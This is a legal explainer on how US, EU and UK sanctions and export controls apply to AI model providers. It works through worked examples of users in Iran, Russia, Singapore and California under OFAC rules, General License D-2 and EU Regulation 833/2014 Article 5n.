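# How Sanctions and Export Controls Apply to AI Model Access and Outputs

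## Sanctions, export controls and the path of a request to a model

Sanctions and export controls are the two main bodies of law through which governments restrict dealings with foreign countries and foreign persons for reasons of security and foreign policy. Sanctions forbid dealings with named persons, governments or territories, often including the supply of services. Export controls require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical information to certain places, persons or uses. A company that offers an AI model over the internet has to consider both, because it serves people it mostly never meets, many of them abroad, and the model's answers may contain technical information. It has to decide whom it may lawfully serve and what its model may tell them under the law of each country where it does business.

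### What sanctions forbid

In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs sanctions. Its main tool is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List, which names thousands of people and organisations. US persons may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person. A company can also be blocked without being on the list. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains the 50 Percent Rule, under which an entity is blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, so two blocked shareholders with a quarter each are enough.

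Other sanctions cover a whole government, a sector of an economy or a territory. In an answer updated on October 26, 2026, OFAC named the territories under broad embargo: Cuba, Iran, North Korea, the Crimea region of Ukraine, and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics. Russia is not among them. OFAC forbids only certain categories of trade with Russia, including some services, so a provider with a Russian customer has to work out whether its service falls into one of those categories. OFAC keeps no single list of countries closed to American business, and it does not certify that a given customer is off its lists.

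The kind of sanction also determines what a provider must do once it finds that a customer is subject to sanctions. If a blocked person has bought prepaid credit for a model, the provider cannot refund the balance and close the account. The balance is now blocked property and must be held in a separate interest-bearing account in the United States. If the user writes from North Korea and no blocked person has an interest in the transaction, the provider rejects the transaction but freezes nothing. In either case, it must report the action to OFAC within ten business days.

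Bans on services matter most for a hosted product, and the Iran rules are a good example. *Part 560—Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), published online by the US government in the eCFR, prohibits unauthorised supply of goods, technology or services to Iran, whether by anyone from the United States or by a US person from anywhere else. The ban covers services performed in the United States, or by a US person abroad, on behalf of a person in Iran or where the benefit is otherwise received in Iran. It applies even if the customer never receives an American product.

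US persons, for these purposes, are US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone inside the country, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, so most OFAC programmes do not bind it directly. The Cuba, Iran and North Korea programmes are exceptions. Under the Iran rules, a foreign company may not knowingly do business with Iran that its American owner could not do, if that owner holds at least half its equity or a majority of its board seats, or otherwise controls it. "Knowingly" includes having reason to know, and the American owner faces the civil penalty. Outside those three programmes, a foreign subsidiary still may not cause a US person to break the rules. That seems hard to avoid if the subsidiary sells access to a model running on its parent's servers in the United States.

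The Council of the European Union adopts EU sanctions, mostly as regulations that apply directly in every member state, and national authorities enforce them and grant licenses. For example, Article 5n of EU Regulation 833/2014 forbids supplying listed services to the Russian government and to entities established in Russia. Britain makes its own sanctions regulations. The Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation handles asset freezes, and the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI) licenses and enforces trade sanctions on services.

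### What export controls restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian and dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Dual-use items have both civil and military or weapons applications. The State Department controls defence articles, related technical data and defence services under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

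According to BIS's *Part 734*, everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies, such as the one for published information. Being subject to the EAR does not in itself mean that a licence is needed, and only a relatively small percentage of exports require a licence application, according to BIS's *Part 730*. The need for a licence can arise from the item, the recipient, the use or the destination.

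Item-based controls start from the Commerce Control List, which describes goods, software and technology by their technical parameters. The exporter finds the item's entry and checks the destination on a country chart to see whether a licence is needed. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which can be a drawing or an explanation. Sending it abroad by any means is an export. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export.

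BIS also controls exports by recipient, using four lists that are separate from OFAC's. BIS (2024) describes them as lists for screening the parties to a transaction. The Entity List comes up most in discussions of AI. A sender needs a licence to supply a company on it with some or all items subject to the EAR, even where a neighbouring company could receive the same item without one.

Control by use is the least familiar kind of control and perhaps the most important for general-purpose software. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, has analysed how these "catch-all" rules would apply to AI models. An exporter needs a licence for an otherwise uncontrolled item if it knows that the item will help someone develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately avoiding the facts.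 BIS can also tell a company, commonly in an is-informed letter, that a stated export might serve such an end, and the company then needs a licence. A separate rule bars US persons from supporting these weapons programmes anywhere in the world without authorisation, even with foreign or freely available software.

CSET acknowledges gaps in the rules. They do not cover people who develop or produce AI without knowledge of a weapons use or notice from BIS, foreign persons abroad working with items outside US jurisdiction, or activity entirely within the United States that involves no foreign person. A model provider will often lack knowledge of a weapons use, since most of its users tell it nothing about themselves.

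The British system has the same parts. The guidance *UK strategic export controls* directs exporters to one consolidated list of military and dual-use items and to the Export Control Joint Unit, which issues the licences. End-use controls also cover unlisted items. Those on weapons of mass destruction extend to technical assistance (instructions, training, consulting and the transfer of technical data) if the person giving it is aware of the weapons purpose or has had notice of it. In the EU, Regulation 2021/821 governs dual-use exports and national authorities grant the licences. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, so British companies exporting from Belfast and London work under different legislation.

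| | Sanctions | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OFAC | BIS (EAR); State Department (ITAR) |
| European Union | Council adopts; national authorities license and enforce | Regulation 2021/821; national authorities license and enforce |
| United Kingdom | Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (asset freezes); OTSI (trade sanctions on services) | Export Control Joint Unit (licences); HM Revenue and Customs (enforcement) |

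These regimes apply cumulatively. Under the EAR, complying with a foreign law does not excuse anyone from American law, and the reverse is also true. A BIS licence does not mean that OFAC or a European authority would accept the same customer.

### Licences, and liability without intent

A licence is official permission to do what would otherwise be unlawful. A specific licence allows a named applicant to carry out a stated transaction. A general licence is a published permission that anyone who meets its terms may use without applying, but a provider relying on one must check for itself that every condition is met. Licence exceptions under the EAR work in much the same way. Some sanctions programmes also exempt certain activities, such as those involving personal communications or informational materials, so the ban never covers them. Much of the law on ordinary people using a chatbot in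 an embargoed country depends on the exact wording of these provisions.

OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, so in many cases a US person is liable even without knowing, or having reason to know, that the transaction was unlawful. BIS can likewise bring an administrative case without proving wilful intent. Intent matters for criminal punishment, which can reach 20 years in prison according to BIS's *Penalties* page.

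Strict liability has exceptions. Some prohibitions, such as the weapons rules and the Iran rule for foreign subsidiaries, apply only if the person has the required knowledge. OFAC also weighs the circumstances before it acts, and it may treat a sensible compliance programme as a reason for leniency. Strict liability is still a difficult starting point for a provider with a very large number of users, because not knowing where a user was may reduce the penalty but is not usually a defence.

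### From the user to the servers and back

An AI model consists largely of model weights, which are learned numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and people use it remotely without receiving the weights.

A customer who deals directly with the provider of a hosted model types a question into an application or has their own software send it through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to the model and receive answers. The request also carries a credential, which ties it to an account, and a network address, which gives a rough and sometimes misleading idea of where the sender is. The provider checks the credential, may screen the text, and passes it to servers that hold the model's weights. The model computes an answer, which the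 provider may also screen before sending it back. The servers can be in any country where the provider has put them.

Very often there is an intermediary between the user and the model's provider. A cloud platform, a large company that rents out computing machines and software, may offer the model to its customers under its own contracts. The platform then has the customer's name and payment details, which the provider may not have. A reseller sells access to a provider's model, with or without the provider's consent. If a person in Tehran uses a reseller in Dubai, the provider may see only the reseller's credential and a server address in Dubai.

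The law might regulate three things along this path:

- **The weights.** These stay put during an ordinary request. They do move when the provider copies them to a data centre abroad or publishes them, and then the question is mainly one of export control: whether the weights are a controlled item, and who receives them.
- **The access.** The user gets the use of the model without getting a copy. This looks like a service, so a sanctions ban on services can apply however harmless the question. Whether remote use is also an export of the software is harder to say.
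- **The answer.** Text leaves the server and reaches a person. If it contains technology in the export-control sense, the provider may have released controlled information, even to a user whose access was otherwise lawful.

A bread recipe sent to a user under embargo raises a problem only because of who receives it, while design data for a missile part sent to a customer in a friendly country may raise one only because of what it contains.

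### Four users

Suppose a US company offers a model hosted on servers in the United States and Ireland. Its two wholly owned subsidiaries, one Irish and one British, can each sign contracts with customers. Four people or firms want to use the model.

A private person in Tehran opens a free account in the chat application and asks it to translate a letter from a relative about family matters. The person is not on any sanctions list and does not work for the Iranian government.

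An engineering company established in Moscow wants to buy API access to an AI model and build the model into its design software. The company is privately owned, none of its owners are blocked persons, and it has no state contracts. The provider has not yet decided which of its three companies would sign the agreement.

The next customer is a Singapore company that wants API access for its programmers. Its office and staff are in Singapore, but a parent company in China owns more than half of it. Neither company is on a US, EU or British list. The sign-up form shows a Singapore address and a Singapore payment card, and it has no field for the owner.

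Lastly, an engineer living in California asks the model for design details of a turbine part that is on the Commerce Control List. The engineer is a foreign citizen on a work visa, not a permanent resident. The sign-up form did not ask about nationality, and the provider knows only that the request came from a Californian address. Some of what the engineer wants may be in published textbooks.

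## When answering a user is a prohibited service under US sanctions

Suppose a person in Tehran asks an AI model for help with a letter from a relative. The request is harmless and the person is on no sanctions list, so the only obstacle under OFAC's rules is the ban on supplying services to Iran. To know whether the ban applies, a provider has to work out who is supplying the service, whether answering counts as a service, where the benefit goes, and whether the user is a blocked person. The provider can then look for an exemption or a licence if it needs one. The Iran regulations (31 CFR part 560) cover these questions in detail, and understanding them makes the programmes for Cuba, North Korea, occupied Ukraine and Russia easier to follow.

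Neither part 560 nor General License D-2, the 2022 licence for internet services to Iran, mentions AI models. OFAC wrote both with other products in mind, so applying them to a chatbot requires inference, and some of those inferences are stronger than others.

### Who supplies the service

The US company in the example is a US person, so the Iran ban applies to it abroad too. Sending requests from Tehran to its servers in Ireland would not avoid the ban.

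Having the Irish subsidiary sign up the user would not help either, because the Iran programme also binds foreign companies under American ownership. US persons, including the parent, may not approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreign person's dealings with Iran if they could not carry out those dealings themselves. The examples in the eCFR text of the regulations include things a software group could easily do without thinking, such as passing an Iranian order or enquiry on to a foreign company, or changing an affiliate's procedures so that it no longer needs the parent's approval to take an Iranian contract. An American citizen who works in the Dublin office is also a US person and can break the rules individually.

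### Whether an answer is a service

Part 560 does not define "services" in general terms. A provider might hope that a chatbot does not count as a service, since the user may pay nothing and no employee works on the request.

The best evidence that the US ban on services to Iran covers free, automated services is General License D-2. OFAC's *Publication of Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations Web General License D-2* (2022) authorises "fee-based or no-cost" services, and its examples include automated translation and web maps. OFAC would have had little reason to license these if the ban did not cover them. D-2 applies only to the extent that a transaction is not already exempt, so it does not prove that every service it names would otherwise be unlawful. Still, if the ban covers machine translation, it is hard to see why it would not cover a model's answer.

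### Where the benefit is received

The test is whether the service benefits someone in Iran, regardless of the user's nationality. Answering a person in Tehran meets the test because that person receives the benefit in Iran. An Iranian citizen living in Toronto can use the chatbot for everyday purposes. An engineer in California is also outside the ban on supplying Iran, even if the engineer is an Iranian citizen, as long as the provider has no reason to know that technology it releases is meant for Iran.

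A service can benefit someone in Iran even when the user is elsewhere, as when a user in Toronto asks for a maintenance manual for a factory in Isfahan. When the provider supplies a person in a third country, the service is prohibited only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that it is intended specifically for Iran or that the customer will build it into something supplied "exclusively or predominantly" to Iran. Suppose an Istanbul company uses the API to run a Persian-language homework application whose users are nearly all in Iran. A provider that knows this falls under the prohibition, whereas one whose customer has a few Iranian users among many others probably does not. The knowledge requirement does not apply when the provider supplies a user in Iran directly.

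Part 560 exempts transactions ordinarily incident to travel to Iran, including buying goods and services for personal use inside the country. A Canadian tourist who uses an existing account from a Tehran hotel seems to fit that exemption, but a Tehran resident does not, though their requests may look identical to the provider.

The regulations presume that the benefit of a service performed for the Iranian government is received in Iran, wherever the provider performs it. They therefore treat an Iranian embassy in Paris like a ministry in Tehran.

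### Whether the user is blocked

The Iranian government and all Iranian financial institutions, including privately owned banks, are blocked even if OFAC has not put them on the SDN List. The definition of the government includes its agencies and political subdivisions, anyone it owns or controls, and anyone else to the extent that they act for it. For example, a city council clerk acts for the government when drafting a council notice, but not when asking about a family letter.

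A provider that only checks customers' names against the SDN List would miss many of these users. The person in Tehran does not work for the government and is not asking on anyone else's behalf, so the provider does not have to freeze anything. But the provider is still supplying a service to Iran, which is unlawful unless an exemption or a licence applies.

### Text written to order

Part 560 exempts the export of "information or informational materials", commercial or otherwise, in any format. The definition includes, but is not limited to, publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news wire feeds. A chatbot's answer is text sent to a reader, so the exemption might cover it.

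The exemption does not cover material "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction, and a model's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. It also excludes substantive alteration or enhancement of existing material, as well as marketing and business consulting services. Translating a letter is not clearly more likely to qualify than answering a question, since the provider's model produces a new text for one person.

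There is a reasonable argument that the exemption also covers material that does not yet exist. The statute behind it, a provision of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not expressly require the material to exist already. OFAC added that condition. OFAC's own definition of exempt material includes news wire feeds, and journalists write most of a feed's stories after the customer has subscribed. But every subscriber gets the same stories, so a feed is closer to a magazine than to a text written for one reader. OFAC also makes a narrow exception for prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated periodicals, which would be unnecessary if future writing were generally exempt.

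The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with OFAC on this condition in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), deferring to the agency's reading of the statute. The defendant was a chemical engineer who had marketed a planning program and its database to Iranian companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* to stop deferring to agencies in that way, so a provider could argue the point again. But relying on that argument to serve Iran before a court has accepted it would be risky.

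The exemption works better for a product that finds a published article and returns it unchanged. Even then, it would not cover every export, because its definition excludes certain items controlled under export law.

Part 560 also exempts postal, telephonic and other personal communications that do not transfer anything of value. This exemption covers the relative's letter but probably not the translation, which is useful work that a company has done for the recipient.

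### The licence for internet communications

OFAC first licensed certain internet services for Iranians in March 2010, which it says was to support the free flow of information to individual citizens. General License D-2 replaced an earlier licence from 2014. In May 2024, *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) moved D-2 into section 560.540, which superseded it, according to OFAC's answer on the changes. A provider therefore has one licence to satisfy. The section adopted D-2's provisions with some amendments, so D-2's wording is a good guide to how the licence works, but a provider should check each condition against the current section.

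D-2 authorises services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet". Its examples are instant messaging, chat and email, social networking, sharing photos and films, web browsing, blogging, social media and collaboration platforms, video conferencing, gaming, e-learning platforms, automated translation, web maps and user authentication. It also authorises cloud-based services that support any of these or any other transaction the Iran regulations permit. The authorisation covers both paid and free services.

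Automated translation is authorised by name. It is less clear whether a general chatbot is authorised, because the word "chat" appears beside instant messaging and email and most naturally means people talking to each other.

The other examples in D-2 support a broad reading. Gaming and web maps have little to do with people sending each other messages, and the words "such as" before the examples indicate that the list is not complete. Together, the examples look like ordinary consumer internet services, and a chatbot that explains a web page or helps with schoolwork is similar to some of them. D-2 also excludes web hosting for commercial websites in Iran, which OFAC would hardly have needed to do if the licence already excluded all commercial use.

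However, the licence's examples are still examples of services incident to communications. Writing a payroll program for an Iranian company, or planning its production line, is not incident to a communication merely because the request and the answer travel over the internet. If it were, the licence would authorise almost any service that a company could deliver online, and the general ban would prohibit very little.

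This is difficult for the provider in practice because a general chatbot does all of these things through one text box. The provider could judge the product as a whole, as one would judge a web browser, and accept that some users will do work the licence does not name. Or it could judge each use and offer Iranian users a narrower product, perhaps translation and help with messages. D-2 does not say which approach is right. The narrower product is much safer, but the provider would still have to meet the following conditions.

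- It must not know, or have reason to know, that the service is intended for the Iranian government. There is a separate allowance for certain free, publicly available services to the government, but it is narrower and does not include automated translation by name.
- The user must not be blocked on other grounds, for example under a terrorism programme. This exclusion has no condition of knowledge.
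- Any application the user downloads must have a low enough export classification. D-2 accepts software that is EAR99, the residual class for items not on the Commerce Control List, or that falls in one entry for mass-market encryption software.
- The activity must not need a BIS licence under the weapons and end-user rules. OFAC's permission does not replace one.

US banks may process transfers for an authorised service, but not if the money passes through a bank blocked for terrorism or weapons proliferation. A paid account can therefore be lawful even when the customer has no lawful way to pay for it.

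The Irish and British subsidiaries can use the licence too. Part 560 allows American-owned foreign companies to do what a general licence allows US persons to do, with some exclusions. The provider could therefore serve the person in Tehran through any of its three companies, as far as OFAC is concerned.

### What the 2026 campaign changed

This licence has so far survived a severe tightening of the Iran programme. Steptoe, a law firm, notes in *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* that the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum in June 2026 that contemplated sanctions relief. On August 24 the Treasury instead began a sanctions campaign called Operation Economic Outcast.

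OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists the licences the agency has suspended indefinitely. The August 24 suspensions covered educational activities by US persons in third countries, noncommercial personal remittances, services for conferences, sports exchanges, academic exchanges, and certain educational services. On September 8 OFAC also suspended authorisations for overflight payments, aircraft safety, bunkering and emergency repairs, and temporary visits by civil aircraft.

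Neither group includes section 560.540, the provision that lets foreign subsidiaries rely on general licences, or the provision that lets banks transfer funds for authorised transactions, so all three were still in force as of the September 8 notice. Sales of food and medicine under general licence also continued.

An AI provider could most easily go wrong on education. OFAC has suspended the licence that covered certain educational services, but D-2 names e-learning platforms, and the section that incorporated D-2 is still in force. A company that hosts a learning platform is therefore in a different position from a university that used the suspended licence to teach students in Iran. An AI tutor falls somewhere between the two, and the surviving licence may not authorise everything the suspended one did.

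Anyone not covered by a general licence is now very unlikely to get a specific one. OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) set a presumption of denial for specific licence applications from September 10, except where the law requires otherwise or in circumstances such as risk to life, limb or environmental safety. D-2 had invited applications for services it did not list, to support internet freedom in Iran. An application for a general-purpose chatbot could still cite that aim, but it would now face the presumption of denial. The same notice announced a settlement with an individual who had advised an Iranian software company, so OFAC clearly treats advice as a service.

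The provider may translate the letter for the person in Tehran. D-2 lists translation as a service, price does not matter, and none of the exclusions applies on these facts. This conclusion is fairly safe as long as section 560.540 remains in force. Whether the provider may open the whole chatbot to the same person depends on the broader reading of the licence, which is arguable and much less certain.

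### Iran's technology sector and providers outside the United States

The rules described so far bind US persons and the companies they own. The Treasury can also use secondary sanctions to threaten foreign companies with no American connection. Arnold & Porter's *A Tale of Two Sanctions Programs* (2026) explains that secondary sanctions work by cutting a company off from the American financial system and market.

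On August 24, 2026, the Treasury extended secondary sanctions to five more sectors of the Iranian economy, including technology. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* attributes the move to Iran's efforts to obtain advanced technology and build it into its weapons. According to Baker McKenzie, Executive Order 13902 of January 2020 lets the Treasury put a company on the SDN List for operating in one of these sectors or for knowingly engaging in a significant transaction involving one, even without a US link.

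The determination did not define the technology sector, according to International Trade Insights (2026). The definitions OFAC updated on October 1, as reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 1, 2026* (2026), cover construction, mining, manufacturing, textiles and finance but still not technology. A foreign AI company therefore cannot tell from them whether "technology" covers electronics makers, the whole Iranian software industry, or any business that depends on advanced tools.

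OFAC defines Iran's financial sector broadly, to include providing goods, services or technology to that sector. Under this definition, a foreign company that sells model access to an Iranian bank may itself be operating in Iran's financial sector, and so be at risk regardless of how OFAC defines the technology sector. If OFAC defined the technology sector in the same way, a foreign company that supplies models to Iranian software companies could count as part of that sector too.

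However, OFAC describes the risk as applying to a significant transaction for the supply of significant goods or services used in connection with a sector. A free translation for a private person hardly fits that description, whoever provides it. It would also be odd for OFAC to punish a French company for a service that an American company may lawfully provide, though the French company would surely want written confirmation. Annual API contracts with Iranian developers are more likely to qualify as significant. Foreign banks that knowingly handle significant payments for companies designated under the order also risk losing their American accounts, so a provider's bank may refuse such business before the Treasury acts.

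### Cuba, North Korea and occupied Ukraine

The other broad embargoes also prohibit supplying the service to an ordinary resident unless an exception applies, but they differ in how they structure the ban and what they permit.

| Programme | How the ban works | Nearest permission for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Services to Iran, or whose benefit someone receives there | Section 560.540, free or paid |
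| Cuba | Dealings in property in which Cuba or a Cuban national has an interest | A separate licence for internet communications, to be checked against the 2026 measures |
| North Korea | Services to North Korea | No comparable broad licence |
| Crimea, so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics | Services to the occupied regions | Narrower licences for personal communications online |

Unlike the other sanctions programmes, the Cuban regulations, which date from 1963, rest on the idea of property, which is wide enough to include services and contracts. Because they refer to Cuban nationals, citizenship can matter in a way that it does not under the Iran test. A separate general licence deals with Cubans who have settled abroad. OFAC broadened the Cuban licence for internet communications in May 2024, bringing it closer to the Iranian one. The US government then issued new orders against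 Cuba in January and May 2026, so the 2024 wording may no longer hold.

Foreign providers also face a sector rule for Cuba. Under OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 2(a)(i)(A) of Executive Order 14404* (2026), foreign persons who operate in Cuba's technology sector have been exposed to sanctions since November 5, 2026. The rule also covers those who "have operated" in the sector, so a company may not be able to remove the risk by leaving.

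For North Korea, the provider should refuse unless it has specific permission. Existing permissions cover such things as telecommunications, mail and the work of aid organisations, and a chatbot does not fit them well.

In occupied Ukraine, the licences cover services incident to personal communications, such as messaging and browsing. There is a reasonable argument that they cover a translation tool, but almost none that they cover a coding assistant for a business in Donetsk. The ban applies to only part of Ukraine, and the provider may be free to serve the rest, but a user's account may well list the location only as "Ukraine".

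### Russia and the Moscow engineering company

Russia is not under a broad embargo, so the content of a service matters from the start. Executive Order 14071, issued in April 2022, lets the Treasury ban categories of services to anyone located in Russia. The Treasury has banned accounting and management consulting, among others.

The most relevant ban is a determination of June 12, 2024, which took effect that September 12. It covers IT consultancy and design services, as well as IT support and cloud-based services for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software, such as computer-aided design programs. OFAC's guidance counted both technical advice and writing an application's code as IT consultancy and design. It described cloud-based services as including the delivery of such software over the internet.

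OFAC still prohibited some services to Russia in autumn 2026, which is consistent with the determination remaining in force. OFAC can amend a determination or issue licenses that make exceptions to it at any time, so a provider should check the current text. The rest of this section assumes that the June 2024 terms still apply.

The Moscow company would build the model into its design software, and the ban applies even though the company is privately owned. The provider could argue that it supplies a general model, not a design program, and that the Moscow company creates the combined product. That argument has some force as a reading of the words "cloud-based services".

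The argument that the service is not covered is weaker on these facts than in the abstract. The provider knows what the API is for, and a hosted model that runs inside a design program looks very much like a cloud-based service for design software. If the model also writes the code that connects the two, or the provider's staff advise on the integration, the ban on IT consultancy and design services becomes relevant too. A separate 2023 ban covers architecture and engineering services to persons in Russia. A model that proposes the dimensions of a beam may be performing an engineering service, though the determination and its guidance were not written with this kind of software in mind.

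The exceptions do not cover this contract. They apply to such things as services to Russian subsidiaries of American companies and software that the Commerce Department has authorised for Russia. A general licence for internet communications with Russia covers messaging and web browsing, but not a design tool for an engineering firm. The US company should refuse the contract unless OFAC grants a specific licence. This conclusion is an inference, since the determination does not name AI models, but I don't think it is a close case.

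The answer might be different if the same company only wanted a chatbot to translate its correspondence. Translation is neither design software nor IT consultancy, so the provider would have a fair argument that no OFAC ban covers it, though export controls could still apply.

If the provider's Irish subsidiary signs the contract instead, the Russia rules do not bind it directly, but using the parent's servers in the United States would bring the deal back under them. If the subsidiary uses only the Irish servers, the parent must stay out of the deal, because the executive order also forbids US persons to approve or facilitate a foreign person's transaction that they could not carry out themselves. That is difficult when the parent develops the model and runs the systems the subsidiary depends on. A subsidiary that acted alone would still have to comply with the EU's ban on services to companies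 established in Russia.

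## When model access is a prohibited service under EU and UK sanctions

The Irish subsidiary would breach Article 5n(1)(g) of Regulation 833/2014 if it sold model access to the Moscow engineering company. Since 25 November 2025, that provision has banned providing artificial intelligence services to the Russian government and to entities established in Russia. It describes these services as access to models, or to platforms for training, fine-tuning and inference (running a model to get an output). Because the ban explicitly covers model access, the subsidiary does not have to ask, as its American parent does, whether a hosted model resembles cloud-based design software.

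UK sanctions do not ban AI services by name. The British subsidiary therefore has to work out whether model access fits categories that the government wrote for business software and professional services, and the answer depends much more on what the customer does with the model.

### What the EU ban covers

When Article 5n took effect in June 2022, it covered accounting, auditing, tax advice, business consulting and public relations. The Council has since added other services, including legal advice, engineering, IT consultancy, advertising and satellite imagery. It added AI services in its nineteenth package of Russia sanctions, on 23 October 2025. According to Chambers' *EU releases 19th sanctions package against Russia and Belarus*, the package also increasingly targeted companies outside Russia. For most earlier additions, companies had a set period to end existing contracts, but for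 AI services the Council set only a start date, about a month after the package.

The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), an FAQ last updated on 22 January 2026, explains that the AI ban covers two kinds of service. One is hosting a trained model for customers to use, often through an API. The Commission's examples include large language models for text generation or analysis, image and video generators, and specialised models for translation, transcription or writing code. The other is providing the computing power and tools that customers use to train a model, adapt an existing one with their own data, or run their own model.

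A related ban, Article 5n(1)(h), covers high-performance computing, including rented graphics processors. A Moscow company that has downloaded an open-weight model therefore cannot rent servers from an EU company to run it. The ban on IT consultancy generally does not cover ordinary cloud services, such as file storage, but a separate ban covers certain business, design and banking software delivered online.

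The AI ban applies whatever the content of the request, which produces some odd results. In *Jemerak*, a 2024 case about the notarised sale of a Russian company's property, the EU's Court of Justice held that an interpreter who translates during the signing is not giving legal advice. The ban on legal services therefore does not stop a human interpreter from translating for a Russian company. But a provider that gives the company a translation model breaks the AI ban, even if the company uses it on the same contract.

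The price probably makes no difference either. Article 5n(1)(g) does not mention payment, and the Commission treats free legal advice to Russian companies the same way as paid advice. The Commission's answer on tourism gives providers only a weak argument that a free public chatbot falls outside the ban. That answer excludes mass-market travel publications and describes the banned services as consultative work done for a fee or under contract, so a provider could compare its chatbot to a guidebook. But the Commission took that reading from the United Nations classification that defines tourism services. The AI ban does not use that classification, and the Commission explains the ban in terms of access.

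The harder cases are products that contain a model but are sold as something else. The Commission describes a customer who uses a hosted model to get an output from a prompt or other data. A writing program with a prompt box fits that description well, but an email service that uses a model to filter spam fits it poorly, since the customer never works with the model. The boundary is unclear, and a company that sells ordinary business software to Russian customers can cross it by adding an AI assistant in an update.

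Article 5n also bans ancillary services such as technical assistance, brokering and financing. For example, a consultant in Paris is barred from helping a Moscow company connect its systems to a third party's model, at least where supplying that model would itself be a prohibited service.

### Who counts as a Russian customer

The AI ban does not cover private individuals, even those who live in Moscow, though the EU's asset freezes still apply to anyone on its lists. Article 5n does not cover the person in Tehran, both because they are an individual and because they live in Iran.

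A private account can still be a problem. If an employee of the Moscow company uses a personal subscription to write the company's tender documents, the company benefits from the service, and Article 5n forbids indirect as well as direct supply. The Commission has not addressed this case in its answers. A provider has little reason to suspect a single private user who asks varied questions, but fifty accounts registered with one company's email addresses would be hard to explain as personal use.

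For companies, the test is where the legal person is established:

- **A foreign branch of a Russian company** has no legal personality of its own, so it counts as established in Russia. The Berlin branch of a Moscow bank may not have access, even if everyone who works there lives in Germany.
- **A foreign subsidiary of a Russian company** is a separate legal person, and the provider may serve it unless the service is really for the benefit of the Russian parent.
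- **A Russian subsidiary of a Western company** is established in Russia, so the ban applies to it regardless of who owns it.

It can be hard to tell who benefits from a service provided to a foreign subsidiary. In the Commission's examples from legal services, advice to an EU subsidiary about leasing cars for its local staff mostly benefits the subsidiary, whereas advice on a new corporate structure for the worldwide group probably benefits the parent too. By analogy, a Russian company's Dutch subsidiary could use a chatbot to answer Dutch customers but could not use the API to process drawings for engineers in Moscow. The provider may be unable to tell from the sign-up form which use the subsidiary intends, and the subsidiary's API traffic may well serve both.

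Article 5n does not affect the Singapore customer because its parent is Chinese. If the parent were Russian, the provider would have to ask what the Singapore programmers were building and for whom.

Western corporate groups can breach the ban by accident. For example, a German manufacturer might buy an AI assistant for all its staff, including forty people at its Russian subsidiary. Giving those forty access requires an authorisation from a national authority. The authority may grant one if the service is exclusively for a Russian entity owned or controlled by a company from the EU, the wider European Economic Area, Switzerland or a listed partner country, even if that company shares control with someone from elsewhere.

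### Who has to obey the EU ban

The Irish subsidiary must comply with EU sanctions because it is an EU company. EU nationals must comply wherever they live, so an Irish citizen who works for the American parent in California may not personally supply the service. The sanctions also apply to foreign companies for the business they do in the EU. An American company that serves the Moscow customer from its servers in Ireland would be taking a serious risk, because part of that business takes place in the EU.

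The Irish subsidiary cannot avoid the ban by moving the contract abroad. The Commission says that EU operators serving Russian entities through subsidiaries in third countries could be supplying them indirectly, which Article 5n forbids. That wording may allow sales by a foreign subsidiary that really runs its own business with its own staff and systems, but it probably does not allow a new company in Dubai to sign Russian customers and send their requests to Dublin. Article 12 of the regulation separately forbids knowing and intentional participation in circumvention.

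EU law is more forgiving of honest mistakes than OFAC's strict liability standard. Article 10 of the regulation excuses people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching it. That might help a provider whose Russian customer convincingly posed as a Kazakh one, but not a provider whose invoices showed a Moscow address for the customer.

### The Russian government

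The AI ban covers Russian public bodies, so the Irish subsidiary may not give a ministry a chatbot account. Article 5n(4) requires prior authorisation to supply the Russian government with services that the article does not ban, including utilities. The Commission counts Russian embassies as part of the government.

An AI provider may not sell a Russian ministry access to its model, and it needs authorisation to sell the ministry file storage.

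In April 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) removed the prior authorisation requirement for services that are strictly necessary for Russian embassies and consulates in EU countries to function. The change applies only to services that the regulation does not already restrict, so it does not allow suppliers to provide these missions with a chatbot. An older provision lets national authorities approve legal, engineering and IT consultancy services for the missions, but it does not cover AI services.

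### Exemptions and derogations

The Commission's overview lists no exemption for AI services. The exemption for medical emergencies and natural disasters covers engineering and satellite services, but not AI services. EU sanctions also have derogations, under which a national authority may authorise a particular supply.

The derogations are more useful. They let a national authority authorise model access that is necessary for humanitarian work, for civil society groups that directly promote democracy, human rights or the rule of law in Russia, or for EU and partner-country embassies there. Other grounds cover critical energy supply and certain metals, infrastructure that human health or environmental safety depends on, civil nuclear work, and electronic communications, but no derogation covers an engineering company that wants better design software.

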